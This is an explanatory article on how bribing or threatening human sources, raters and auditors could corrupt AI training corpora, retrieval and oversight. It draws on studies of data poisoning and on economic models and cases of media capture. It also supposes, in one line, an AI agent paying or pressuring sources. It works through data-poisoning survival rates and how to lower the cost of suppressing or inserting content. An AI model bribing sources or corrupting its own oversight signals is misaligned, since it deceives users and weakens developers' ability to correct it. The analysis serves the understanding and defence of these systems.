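# How paying or pressuring human sources could corrupt the data AI systems learn from

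## How people's words and judgments reach AI systems

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes by predicting which words should come next. Most of the information it relies on comes directly or indirectly from people. They wrote most of the text the model learned from, publish the pages it looks up to answer questions about recent events, grade its answers and report its failures. Anyone who wants to change a chatbot's answers can therefore pay or threaten these people instead of tampering with the software. A company, a government or a rich individual could do this. If it had money to spend, so could an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking its own actions. Here, a *source* is any person or organization whose writing an AI system learns from or looks up, or whose judgment corrects it.

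A hypothetical company sells an air purifier that cleans well but gives off too much ozone, which irritates the lungs. A household appliance reviewer, respected for years of careful tests on her own website, measures the ozone. Before she publishes, the company offers her a yearly advertising contract, and both sides understand that she will leave out the ozone figure. Her review accurately praises the purifier's low noise, cheap filters and dust removal. The company has not interfered with any AI system and may not have had one in mind, but the review still reaches AI systems through three channels, at different speeds.

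### Crawling and the training corpus

The slowest channel is the training corpus, the text a model learns from before its release. Building a corpus starts with crawling, in which a program follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away its archive and adds a new crawl about once a month. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl took two weeks and covered 33.1 million registered domains.

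The reviewer's text enters the archive without any effort on her part if her site allows the crawler and delivers the text as ordinary HTML. Many pages fail one of these conditions. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of the archive by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found that pages from a network of Chinese public relations firms were saved as empty shells because they were built with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. Many publishers now block crawlers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tracked state-funded news outlets through the English crawls. They found that the number of pages from editorially independent outlets fell several-fold from late 2024, while the number from government-controlled outlets changed far less. They attribute the drop to publishers opting out.

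Developers then filter what the crawler collected. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each step. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam addresses, repetitive pages and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored every document for quality, and the developers repeated the best-scoring text up to seven times. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the final mix.

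A clear, well-organised review has good prospects under such a procedure. The classifier had learned to favour text resembling explanatory answers and chatbot dialogues, and nothing in its score reflects who paid for a page. Automated spam fares much worse. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that a comment posted by a bot ends up in a corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages; 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text; and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplied together:

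0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

That is still a larger share of documents than Wikipedia's 0.067% in the corpus they used for comparison. But the reviewer already has a page, so the smallest factor in the product disappears for her, apart from the filters. Her text is also the body of the page, which extraction tools aim to keep. Graf and colleagues did not estimate the odds for a site's own author, which are presumably much better.

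A model does not necessarily learn from text that reaches the archive. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from a Russian site, Reliable Russian News, but could not get a large Meta model to reproduce any of the site's text, though a model may absorb a claim without being able to recite it. Developers also rewrite some text before training. The Olmo developers used another language model to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which can separate a claim from the person who made it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from crude attack strings but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift beliefs, so paid opinions seem more likely than technical exploits to survive it.

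Corruption in a corpus can last for years. *Olmo 3*, published in 2025, used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so it missed any correction made that April. If the reviewer restores the ozone figure, later crawls will pick up the new version, and developers who keep only the latest of several near-identical pages, as the Olmo team did, may drop the old one before training future models. Publishers can also send Common Crawl legal opt-out requests, but its handling of them is disputed. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that the foundation denies lying to publishers. These requests don't remove copies that developers have already downloaded.

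A complete retrain is probably not the only fix for a model that has already learned the text, though DFRLab says it is. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted preferences and found that later training in following instructions weakened the preferences but did not reliably remove them. A developer can also train against a preference if they know exactly what to correct, but nobody knows to do that for a purifier.

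### Retrieval at question time

Retrieval works much faster. When a user asks whether the purifier is safe in a bedroom, the system turns the question into search queries, fetches pages, selects passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages and often links to them. In the invented case, the review ranks high because other sites have linked to the reviewer for years, and the chatbot replies that an experienced tester found the machine quiet and effective.

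Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, stress that the data a model learned from is separate from the sources it looks up, even where both include the same pages. A developer can change the latter overnight. They report that Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers averaged 3.83% until 7 August 2026 and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. The drop began the day ChatGPT changed how it spreads its search queries, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause for certain.

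A corrupted page therefore misleads through retrieval only while it stays online and the system keeps retrieving it. The reviewer can restore the figure, or the developer can block her domain. Blocking suits a propaganda site with nothing else to offer, but it is a poor remedy for a reviewer who was paid or pressured, because it removes ten years of honest tests along with one bad page.

Someone also has to notice when a source's errors are no longer being corrected. Klonick and DiResta's other example is Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, which apparently did not update any articles between 24 April and late August 2026. Other AI systems still treated it as a live reference, and one estimate counted roughly 356,000 citations to it in their answers. The case involved no bribery, but it shows how long a source can keep supplying answers after the process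 that corrected its errors has stopped.

### Ratings, audits and incident reports

After a model has learned from its corpus, developers adjust it with *oversight signals*, which are human judgments used to train, test or approve an AI system. Most commonly, a rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher on those predictions. Other oversight signals come from auditors, who test a system and judge its safety, and from users and employees who report incidents.

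Suppose a rater compares two answers about the purifier, one of which warns about ozone, citing a measurement from an obscure forum. The rater checks the respected reviewer's site, finds nothing about ozone, and marks the warning as unsupported. Nobody has bribed the rater, who has done the job conscientiously. One such mark changes little, but many would make the chatbot less likely to give a true warning. The company could also approach raters or auditors directly to corrupt their judgments.

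A bad rating keeps affecting AI systems as long as developers use it or a model trained on it. To undo its effects, they must discard the suspect ratings, refit the model that predicts preferences and repeat the later training. This takes less computation than starting again. Building the base model took over 90% of all the computation for Olmo 3, although developers who do more later training would have more to repeat. It is harder to know which ratings to discard. A mistaken audit stands until someone repeats the test, and if nobody files an incident report, there is no record to correct.

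### What counts as capture

*Capture* is a state in which an outside actor's payments or threats, rather than the source's own judgment, determine what the source says or leaves out. The term comes from the economics of regulation, where it describes agencies that come to serve the industries they should police. Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, recounts how the term entered the study of news media and reserves it for whole systems in which most or all outlets belong to a cartel of government and business. The political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi uses it more loosely, for media "with vested interests, and not just the government, using them for other purposes". CIMA (2015), a centre for international media assistance, reprints her definition.

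For AI systems, the captured source can be a single reviewer, scientist, Wikipedia editor or rater, but some caution from the media literature still applies. In *A Typology*, Dragomir (2022) calls an outlet captured only when control over it is persistent and systemic, and he treats merely politicised outlets separately. The reviewer in the invented case is captured only on one company's products.

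*Payment* means any benefit given for content or silence, such as cash, advertising, access, contracts or a job. *Pressure* means any threatened or inflicted harm, such as a lawsuit, harassment, exposure, dismissal or violence. The two can overlap, since an advertiser who pays can also stop paying. The terms don't have to be stated. Dragomir describes editors who see critical outlets lose state advertising while friendly ones keep it, and who adjust without being told to. An investigator may find no bribe in such a newsroom. State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) classifies outlets that are privately owned but depend on government contracts or advertising as "captured private" media.

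Someone can use payment or pressure for *suppression*, which means getting true material left out or removed, or for *insertion*, which means getting material of their choice published. The missing ozone figure is an example of suppression. If the company had supplied a paragraph for the review, that would have been insertion.

Suppression works because a source that has been paid or pressured keeps the reputation it earned beforehand, so readers still take its silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose one air purifier in five has an ozone problem, and an honest reviewer reports such a problem nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. A reader who sees no warning can then lower the probability of a problem from 20% to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). But if the company has paid the reviewer not to mention ozone problems, the lack of a warning carries no information and the probability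 is still 20%. A reader or chatbot that trusts the review underestimates the risk by a factor of about eight, though a fact-checker could go through every line of the review without finding an error.

American consumer law recognises that a business can deceive customers by hiding some reviews, even if every review it shows is sincere. The Federal Trade Commission's *Warning Letter* (2025) is a notice to businesses the agency suspects of rigging reviews. The rule that accompanies it forbids a business to present the customer reviews on its site as all or most of those it received when it has hidden the negative ones. The rule also bars groundless legal threats, physical threats and intimidation aimed at getting a customer's review taken down.

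Several similar practices differ from capture. If the company sends the reviewer laboratory data and she changes her mind because the data are good, she has been honestly persuaded and the judgment is still hers. Sponsorship may alter a text, but disclosing it warns the reader. FTC staff guidance permits incentives for customer reviews as long as nobody requires a particular sentiment, but paying for five stars breaks the rule even with a disclosure. The ban on buying a sentiment does not cover hired influencers, though hiding their connection to the company could break other laws. Disclosure protects human readers better than it protects models, because software that strips a page down to its main text can easily remove a "sponsored" banner.

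A hacker alters the review against the reviewer's will, and she will correct it once she notices. A spammer posts on other people's pages and has no reputation of their own. A *fabricated source* is a site, institute or persona that someone creates to look independent, and it starts with no track record. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites, covered in the DFRLab audit, is a real example. *Data poisoning*, the usual term in computer security, means placing material in a system's data to change its behaviour. The term covers spam, fabricated sources and captured sources that insert text, but it fits suppression poorly because suppression adds no material.

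### Four claims that must hold together

The worry about captured sources rests on a chain of four claims:

1. An outside actor can capture sources at a price it can bear.
2. What those sources write or decide reaches AI systems.
3. It changes what the systems say or do.
4. It escapes notice for long enough to matter.

If any one of these claims is false, there is little harm even if the others are true. Making one claim true can also make another less likely. An obscure blog may be cheap to pay but have little influence in retrieval, while a famous newspaper has more influence but costs more and has rivals who would enjoy exposing it. Planting the same message in more places should change a model more, but it also gives investigators more to find.

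Evidence for one claim can come from a setting that doesn't test another. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports the second and third claims for state-controlled media. But governments often own such outlets openly, so the finding bears little on whether hidden payments to an apparently independent source would go unnoticed. A real operation would need all four claims to hold for the same sources at the same time.

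## Economic models of buying and threatening the media

Capturing a source can do harm only if someone can afford it. Economists have modeled how much it should cost a politician to keep newspapers and television stations quiet, and these models are a starting point for estimating the cost of capturing the sources that AI systems use. Only some of the models' assumptions carry over to AI.

### Buying silence from competing outlets

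Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, set up a game between an incumbent politician who wants re-election, a number n of identical media outlets, and the voters. The incumbent is either good or bad. Voters cannot tell which by election day, because the results of a war or a building programme may take years to appear. The game has four steps:

1. If the incumbent is bad, the outlets may obtain proof of it, and in that case they all obtain the same proof. They never find proof against a good incumbent.
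2. The incumbent learns what they have found and privately offers each outlet a payment for silence.
3. Each outlet either takes the payment and publishes nothing, or refuses it and publishes the proof.
4. Voters read whatever has appeared, then re-elect the incumbent or choose an unknown challenger.

If only one outlet publishes the story, it earns an amount a from the readers the story attracts. If several publish, they split a equally. A single report is enough to inform every voter and make a bad incumbent lose the election. Silencing only some of the outlets therefore wouldn't help her, so she pays all of them or none.

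Suppose five outlets hold the proof and an exclusive is worth $2 million. The incumbent must pay each outlet the full $2 million to keep quiet, even though Besley and Prat give her all the bargaining power. If all five published, each would earn only $400,000. But an outlet that receives an offer knows the incumbent expects the other four to accept, because otherwise she would not make it. If the outlet refuses, it will be alone with the story and earn $2 million, so it will not accept less.

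She also loses something in getting the money to them. For an outlet to receive one dollar, she has to spend τ dollars (the Greek letter tau). This transaction cost covers legal obstacles, the risk of prosecution and the trouble of disguising the payment. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private companies with many shareholders. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward, since the government can pass a regulation that helps one of them. The incumbent buys silence if the whole bill comes to less than r, the value to her of staying in office:

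n × τ × a < r

With τ at 1.5, silencing the five outlets costs 5 × 1.5 × $2 million = $15 million. If two owners own all five, the incumbent needs only two agreements, and the cost falls to 2 × 1.5 × $2 million = $6 million. An incumbent who values office at $10 million would therefore pay off the two owners but not five independent outlets, although readers would see five outlets in either case.

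An incumbent can also offer outlets interviews in exchange for silence, at no expense to herself. This works if each outlet gains more from an interview shared with all the others than from being the only one to report the scandal. That is less likely when there are more outlets, so competition again makes the scandal harder to suppress.

Besley and Prat also let outlets decide how much to spend on investigation. The incumbent then has to bribe only the outlets that found proof, so the money goes to those with the best reporters. An outlet that expects a bribe has a reason to investigate harder, since being paid to withhold evidence is worth as much as an exclusive.

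The model fits rough data from 88 countries. Where the state held more than 30% of the leading newspapers' market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where newspaper ownership was concentrated, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn that these figures don't prove causation, and the link could run the other way, because a ruler who stays in office longer has more time to acquire newspapers. Bribe records from Peru give more direct evidence of prices.

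### When competition makes silence cheaper

The protection that competition provides depends heavily on one honest outlet being able to inform everybody. Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, drop that assumption. Some voters look for political news and will find it wherever it appears. The rest choose one outlet for its sport or gossip and learn only the political news it prints. The politician can win with half the voters uninformed, so if fewer than half seek political news and there are enough outlets, he can let a few outlets publish.

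A buyer who leaves some outlets alone can pay each of the others less. An outlet that refuses his money no longer gets an exclusive, because it has to share interested readers with the unpaid outlets. Smaller outlets also have less to lose by accepting. Trombetta and Rossignoli prove that his total spending falls towards zero as the number of outlets grows, provided that profits rise more than proportionally with readership, which can happen when outlets depend on advertising.

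In their example, 40% of voters are interested in politics, profits rise with the square of readership, and the office is worth 1. By their formula, silence costs the politician 0.64 with one outlet and 1.28 with five, but only 0.40 with six, because he can then leave one outlet free. He can afford to control three outlets or six, but not four or five. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but many poor outlets could be cheaper to control than a few prosperous ones.

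### Adding threats

An editor who refuses a payment normally goes back to business as usual. A threat makes refusing expensive. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, take their title from the choice of silver or lead that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges. Their model concerns public officials, but it is general enough to cover editors. Call the official's cost of doing what the group wants c, which includes conscience and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment p. The official gives in if

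b ≥ c − p

so every dollar of credible threat saves a dollar of bribe. The punishment can be violence, but Dal Bó and colleagues also count lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press.

The incumbent could also threaten each of the five outlets with a lawsuit that would cost $1.5 million to defend. An outlet that stays silent still gives up its $2 million exclusive, but one that refuses now has to spend $1.5 million on its defense, so a payment of $500,000 is enough to buy its silence. Her total cost for all five falls from $15 million to 5 × 1.5 × $0.5 million = $3.75 million, plus whatever she spends to make the threat believable. If defending the lawsuit cost more than $2 million, she would not have to pay the outlets anything.

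The group also pays for a bribe only when the official accepts it, and for a punishment only when he refuses, so a threat that nearly always works costs almost nothing. Dal Bó and colleagues describe how the Colombian guerrilla group FARC told 463 mayors to resign in June 2002. Two months later, 222 of them had left office, and the guerrillas had killed two.

When threats are easy to make, groups with less at stake also try to influence officials. In the model, an official facing an active group ends up worse off whether he gives in or refuses, so the ablest candidates choose other careers. It seems plausible that threats would also drive away able investigative reporters and product testers, a loss that would leave no corrupted text to find.

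Threats are less reliable when every outlet must stay silent. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that some officials cannot or will not give in, and in Besley and Prat's game a single refusal makes the plan fail. If each of five outlets has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all five give in is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With two owners, it is 81%. A smear or a lawsuit can also backfire if people take it as a sign that the target is honest.

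Financial security does not necessarily protect sources from threats. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminal groups responded with more violence against them. The higher pay changed how politicians behaved in office rather than attracting more honest candidates. A newspaper that advertisers can't buy might likewise face more lawsuits.

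### The audience as a limit on bias

Outlets in these games either report honestly or stay silent. In Gehlbach and Sonin's (2014) *Government control of the media*, a government instead chooses how often a station misreports the news, though viewers limit how often it can do so. In their 2008 working paper of the same title, the government wants citizens to do something costly, such as turning out for it, that benefits them only if conditions are good. Citizens watch the news to find out whether conditions are good. They know how slanted the station is in general but not whether it is misleading them today, and they switch off if it is too unreliable to help them decide.

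For example, suppose conditions are good one day in five and acting on a good day returns four times the cost. A government that cared only about turnout would have its own station report good conditions on a quarter of the bad days. If the station always reported good conditions, its reports would carry no information and nobody would watch. A government that also wants advertising revenue needs more viewers, so it misreports less.

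If the station is private, the government must compensate the owner for advertising revenue lost because of bias. Transaction costs make this more expensive than controlling its own station, so private stations are less biased. Gehlbach and Sonin quote a Mexican journalist's version of the argument: "telling the truth is good business."

Growth in advertising therefore makes a private outlet harder to bribe but more tempting to take over. A government can seize a station by force at a cost that has little to do with its market price. Between 1999 and 2007, advertising revenue in Russia's main media grew sixfold in real terms, and the Kremlin took control of the independent television network NTV and closed another, TV6. Gehlbach and Sonin think the growth in revenue may have been one motive, alongside Vladimir Putin's greater interest in mobilising the public. NTV's share of viewers fell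 from 17.9% in 2000 to 12.6% in 2001. A company cannot seize an outlet by force. It would have to pay the owner for the advertising revenue and any bribes the owner could expect, so buying the outlet would save it little apart from the transaction costs.

### A bribe that may never have to be paid

Some sources are panels that vote, and these can be far cheaper to corrupt than several newspapers. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack, credited to Andrew Miller, that exploits a weakness in SchellingCoin, a proposed way of settling facts for use on a blockchain. Users vote on whether something is true, and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward, P. The designers hoped that each user would vote truthfully because they expected the others to.

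Imagine a panel voting on whether the ozone-emitting air purifier is safe. It is not, and each member earns $10 for voting with the majority. The manufacturer now makes a public promise. Anyone who votes "safe" will receive $11 from the company if "unsafe" wins, and nothing from the company if "safe" wins. Each member faces these payoffs:

| | Most others vote "unsafe" | Most others vote "safe" |
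|---|---|---|
| **Member votes "unsafe"** | $10 | $0 |
| **Member votes "safe"** | $11, from the company | $10 |

Voting "safe" pays better whatever the others do. If the members care only about money, they all vote "safe", the panel pays their $10 rewards from its own budget, and the company owes nothing. The extra dollar is the epsilon in the name. The promise works even on a member who is certain the plan will fail, because the company bears that risk.

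The company must convince people that it would pay. It could lock the money into a program on the Ethereum blockchain, give it to a trusted third party, or rely on its reputation. On a panel of nine, at most four members can vote "safe" and lose, so $44 would cover the most it could owe. The company must also know how each member voted. If nobody can prove how they voted, the company doesn't know whom to pay, and the promise becomes much less effective.

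The company must promise more if members dislike lying. If voting falsely troubles each member as much as losing $3 would, the promise must exceed $13, though the company still pays nothing if everyone goes along. The free attack fails on any member who would give up more than $10 to avoid a false vote, because that member will vote "unsafe" even when the others don't. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has the same weakness, since an attacker could make a similar promise to the people whose computers maintain its ledger. He suggests that Bitcoin may have survived because attackers can't be sure that enough participants are selfish.

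One remedy is to require a large deposit from each member and to take more of it from the losing side when the vote is closer. The company's promise then has to exceed the deposit as well as the reward. Buterin also considers having a later panel decide which members of the earlier panel deserved a reward. This is fragile, because members who expect an attacker to corrupt some later panel have a reason to cooperate with the attacker now.

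Panels whose members earn nothing for agreeing can also be corrupted. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. He might promise a large sum to any member whose vote is decisive and a token sum to the rest. If everyone votes his way, no single vote is decisive, so he never owes the large sum. Adding members to an audit committee may therefore give less protection than it appears to.

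### Where AI systems break the assumptions

A newspaper that suppresses a scandal loses readers to a rival that prints it, and Gehlbach and Sonin describe how too much bias leaves a station with no audience. This restraint is much weaker for training data, because a crawler copies pages whether they are dull or revealing. Li and colleagues found state media in training corpora from 136 countries and in 114 languages. A broadcaster could lose a third of its audience and still supply as much text as before.

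Buying sources would still cost money. The reviewer in the hypothetical case sets her price by what she would lose, and she still has human readers and a reputation with them. But if people start reading a chatbot's summary of her tests instead of visiting her site, an exclusive earns her less. If the value of an exclusive halved, the formula implies that the total price for the five outlets would also halve, from $15 million to $7.5 million. The real change could be larger or smaller.

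The incumbent in Besley and Prat's game knows who holds the proof, but a company trying to influence a chatbot often won't know whom to pay or pressure. It may not know which pages a developer kept for training, and the person who posted an ozone reading on a forum may be anonymous. Pages that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question are easier to target because chatbots often link to them. Finding and approaching many small sources raises the transaction cost, though AI agents might do that work more cheaply.

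The assumption that one honest outlet informs everyone holds only partly for AI systems. In training, one honest page among billions may have little effect on the model, so the company may not need to silence it. In retrieval, a single page can put the ozone figure into the answer, but only if the system fetches that page. Suppose the system reads only three of the five outlets and the company knows which three. The company can then let the other two publish. Any of the three that refused payment would share the story with those two and earn a third of $2 million, so each will accept about $667,000. At a transaction cost of 1.5, silencing the three costs $3 million, instead of $15 million for all five. The plan could still fail if the two honest reports attract enough links to rise in the search results.

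Language can further reduce the number of sources a buyer needs to pay. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval systems favoured pages in the language of the question or in widely used languages. A careful test published in Czech may do little to correct an English answer, so a buyer concerned about English answers may not need to pay the tester.

### Suppression and insertion have different prices

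Besley and Prat do not model insertion. In their model, outlets can print only what they can prove, and the politician can only hide bad news. They say that allowing outlets to make things up would require a much more complicated model of what readers believe. A model of AI systems has to include insertion, because crawlers collect text without checking whether its claims can be proved.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the politician gives up on silence and pays one of the five outlets to print a contrary story while the other four publish the truth. That outlet gives up only its $400,000 share of a story that everyone has. With the transaction cost, she pays $600,000, one twenty-fifth of the price of silence. In general, the price of silence is higher by a factor of the number of outlets squared. The outlet would probably want more than this, because printing a falsehood risks its reputation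 and perhaps a lawsuit, which the formula leaves out. One false report is also worth much less to her than complete silence. In the original game it would be worth nothing, since voters would learn the truth from the other four outlets. But a chatbot that finds four reports on one side and one on the other might tell the user that the evidence is disputed, which could be enough for a manufacturer.

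An attacker can also insert text without going through the publisher, as with the bot-posted comments that Graf and colleagues studied. They compare this to running a network of fake social media accounts, except that the comments are meant for crawlers. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), an article on propaganda that combines real people's accounts with AI-written text, generating thousands of distinct messages costs almost nothing once the system exists. However, comments lack the authority of a trusted tester's review, and experiments are needed to determine how much text it takes to change a model's answers.

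Suppression is usually expensive, but it costs less when a fact has only one source, as many do. If the reviewer is the only person who has measured the purifier's ozone, n is 1, and on the earlier figures her silence costs $3 million. For a small website, an exclusive might be worth a few thousand dollars. Once five laboratories have published the measurement, paying her achieves very little. Suppression is therefore cheapest for facts that few people have checked, which include much of what people ask chatbots about particular products, local officials and small companies. Insertion is cheap on almost any subject but probably has less effect where there is already a lot of honest material.

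### How much competition filters and honest documents restore

A defender of AI systems could reply that developers take the reader's place. They choose what to train on and which pages to retrieve, so they can drop a bad source much as a subscriber cancels a newspaper. They may also lose customers if their systems give wrong answers. If rivals' chatbots warned about the ozone and a developer's own did not, the developer would have a reason to find out why.

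Filters make crude insertion more expensive. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to plant about 25 comments on crawled pages for one to reach the corpus (1 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 25). That is a real obstacle for an attacker who pays people to write, but a small one if posts cost almost nothing. Filters are less effective against a captured reviewer's well-written page. Customers can punish a developer for a missing fact only if another chatbot supplies it, and developers who draw on the same web archive may all lack it.

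Conflicting documents are a better substitute for the lost competition. A planted claim that the purifier gives off no ozone has to compete with every page that reports ozone, both in training and in the passages a chatbot reads before answering. When the company suppresses reports instead, a single honest test that it overlooked can fill the gap. If the chatbot retrieves that test, the warning has a good chance of reaching the user, because reviews that leave out ozone don't contradict it. Besley and Prat's result then holds fairly well, and the company does have to silence every source.

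Honest documents give this protection only if they come from different people who can each refuse the company's money. A count of web pages doesn't measure how many such people there are, because a hundred sites may repeat the same laboratory's ozone figure. A company that pays the laboratory before the figure comes out doesn't have to pay any of the sites.

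## What bribes, advertising and favours did to news and science

Economists rarely learn what a bribe cost, because both sides hide it. Peru in the 1990s is an exception. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police for President Alberto Fujimori, demanded written receipts from the people he bribed and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) combines these records with testimony, congressional reports and press investigations to list what he paid from 1998 to 2000, when he was working to win Fujimori a third term.

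### Bribe records from Peru

| Who received the money | Usual monthly payment | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | over $3 million |

Television cost the most, mainly because Montesinos needed nearly all of it. In Congress, Fujimori's party held 51 of 120 seats, ten short of a majority. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, so none could demand much. He paid twelve to change party and five more to stay where they were and inform for him. In the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. But any popular channel he failed to buy could broadcast a scandal on its own, as in Besley and Prat's model. Television owners were also richer than judges, although their channels were deep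 in debt. McMillan and Zoido think the owners might have held out for more if their finances had been sounder.

Under a contract worth $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it went out. The channel could not broadcast anything about election candidates without his written approval. Two smaller channels dismissed critical journalists, one in exchange for $50,000 and the other for business help and favours in court. One tabloid sold coverage, charging $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline, $5,000 for a full-page article and $500 for a shorter one.

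No court would have enforced these deals. Montesinos paid by the month, so an owner who broke an agreement would lose the later payments, and Montesinos could use the tapes to ruin anyone who turned on him. He also punished one owner, Baruch Ivcher, as a warning to the others. Ivcher, who held most of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture inside the secret police and on Montesinos's unexplained income, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, and with it his right to own a television channel. A compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders, who later signed the $500,000 contract. The punishment worked, but it led to demonstrations in Lima, a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives and a hearing at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

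Montesinos bought every private channel except Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers that belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*. He may have thought it too small to matter, or its owners may have cared too much about their reputation to sell. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a tape of Montesinos handing $15,000 to another congressman to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who had no subscription. The channels Montesinos had bought then broadcast it too, and the government collapsed.

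One honest channel seems to have been enough, but Channel N's earlier independent reporting had no such effect. Montesinos once boasted that an opposition candidate's press conference "never existed" because no television channel had shown it, although Channel N had. The tape was different because it showed the bribe itself, and it came after two years of weak growth and an election that many Peruvians considered rigged. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma stayed in power after an opposition politician released recordings of him ordering officials to harass his opponents.

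Signed contracts are among the strongest evidence of capture, since they rule out the explanation that the owners of Channel 2 simply liked Fujimori. But McMillan and Zoido measured what Montesinos paid, not what the channels broadcast, so we can't tell from their figures how much coverage the money changed. The records also have gaps. Peru's Congress has released only a fraction of the more than 1,600 tapes it holds, the total for judges is partly a guess, and some witnesses testified in exchange for shorter sentences.

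### Advertising as payment

Most payments to the media leave no such paperwork. Montesinos also used government advertising, and the Peruvian state became the country's biggest advertiser. Buying an advertisement is legal, so an investigator has to compare spending with coverage to infer whether the money also persuaded outlets to hold back criticism.

In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) studied Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with corruption in the national government of the day. This coverage averaged about half a front page per newspaper per month. Di Tella and Franceschelli then compared each newspaper's monthly coverage with what the government spent on advertising in it that month.

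A simple comparison would be misleading. A left-wing government may advertise in a left-wing newspaper to reach its own supporters, and the newspaper may go easy on the government out of sympathy, without any deal between them. Di Tella and Franceschelli therefore compared each newspaper with itself under the same president, and allowed for months in which all four papers ran more or less about corruption. Sympathy between a newspaper and a president is unlikely to rise and fall from month to month. They found that

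change in front pages on corruption = −0.869 × change in advertising, in millions of pesos

A rise of 0.26 million pesos (one standard deviation) in a newspaper's monthly government advertising was associated with 0.23 fewer front pages on corruption that month, or nearly half the average. Without adjusting for each newspaper's political sympathy with the government, the same rise was associated with about 0.52 fewer front pages, so shared politics probably accounts for more than half of the raw pattern. Also allowing each newspaper's coverage to drift over the course of a presidency reduced the estimate to about 0.14 fewer front pages and made it harder to distinguish from chance.

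The researchers also looked at coverage of scandals involving trade unions, the police and the church, and found no statistically significant link with government advertising. If newspapers had just been responding to their readers' appetite for scandal, this coverage should have followed the same pattern as coverage of government scandals. The check is useful but not decisive, because its margin of error is wide enough to hide an effect well over half as large as the one for government scandals.

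A bigger difficulty is that coverage may affect advertising, rather than the other way round. A government that cuts its advertising after a hostile front page produces the same negative correlation as one that buys a friendly front page, even if the newspaper never gives in. The provincial newspaper *Río Negro* reported a bribery scandal involving the governor of Neuquén in December 2002, and by its own account the province began drastically cutting its advertising the same month. The newspaper went to court, and in 2007 Argentina's Supreme Court ruled that the province had violated its right to free speech. For the national newspapers, statistical tests of timing suggest that changes in advertising came before changes in coverage, but Di Tella and Franceschelli don't claim to have proved causation. They add that the government might dislike placing advertisements beside corruption stories,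 or that private advertisers might take up the space when a scandal sells more copies.

Newspapers that received more advertising gave scandals less of the front page, but were not clearly slower to report them. Fear of losing readers may explain the lack of a clear delay, since the two largest papers, *Clarín* and *La Nación*, sold fewer copies in months when they missed scandals that others had reported. Giving scandals less space may also have lost newspapers money. The researchers roughly estimate that it took 1.15 million pesos of advertising to remove one front page of scandal coverage a month, which cost a newspaper 2.07 million pesos in sales. The newspaper would have gained overall only if printing fewer copies saved it a lot of money. The true loss in sales could be smaller, because big scandals increase both sales and front-page coverage.

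A smaller front-page story probably affects an AI system less than it affects a person at a newsstand, because software that extracts an article's text discards its size and position on the page. Fewer or shorter articles would still give the system less text about the scandal to learn from.

Car recalls are a better test of whether readers' tastes explain coverage that favours advertisers. The manufacturer wants as little coverage as possible, while readers want to know whether their car is dangerous. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by their own advertisers, especially to the more severe ones. A newspaper that was only following its readers should have covered the severe faults most fully. The study covers recalls between 2000 and 2014 and measures how regularly each manufacturer advertised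 in the newspaper over the two years before a recall. Because that advertising came before the recall, it could not have been a reaction to the recall coverage.

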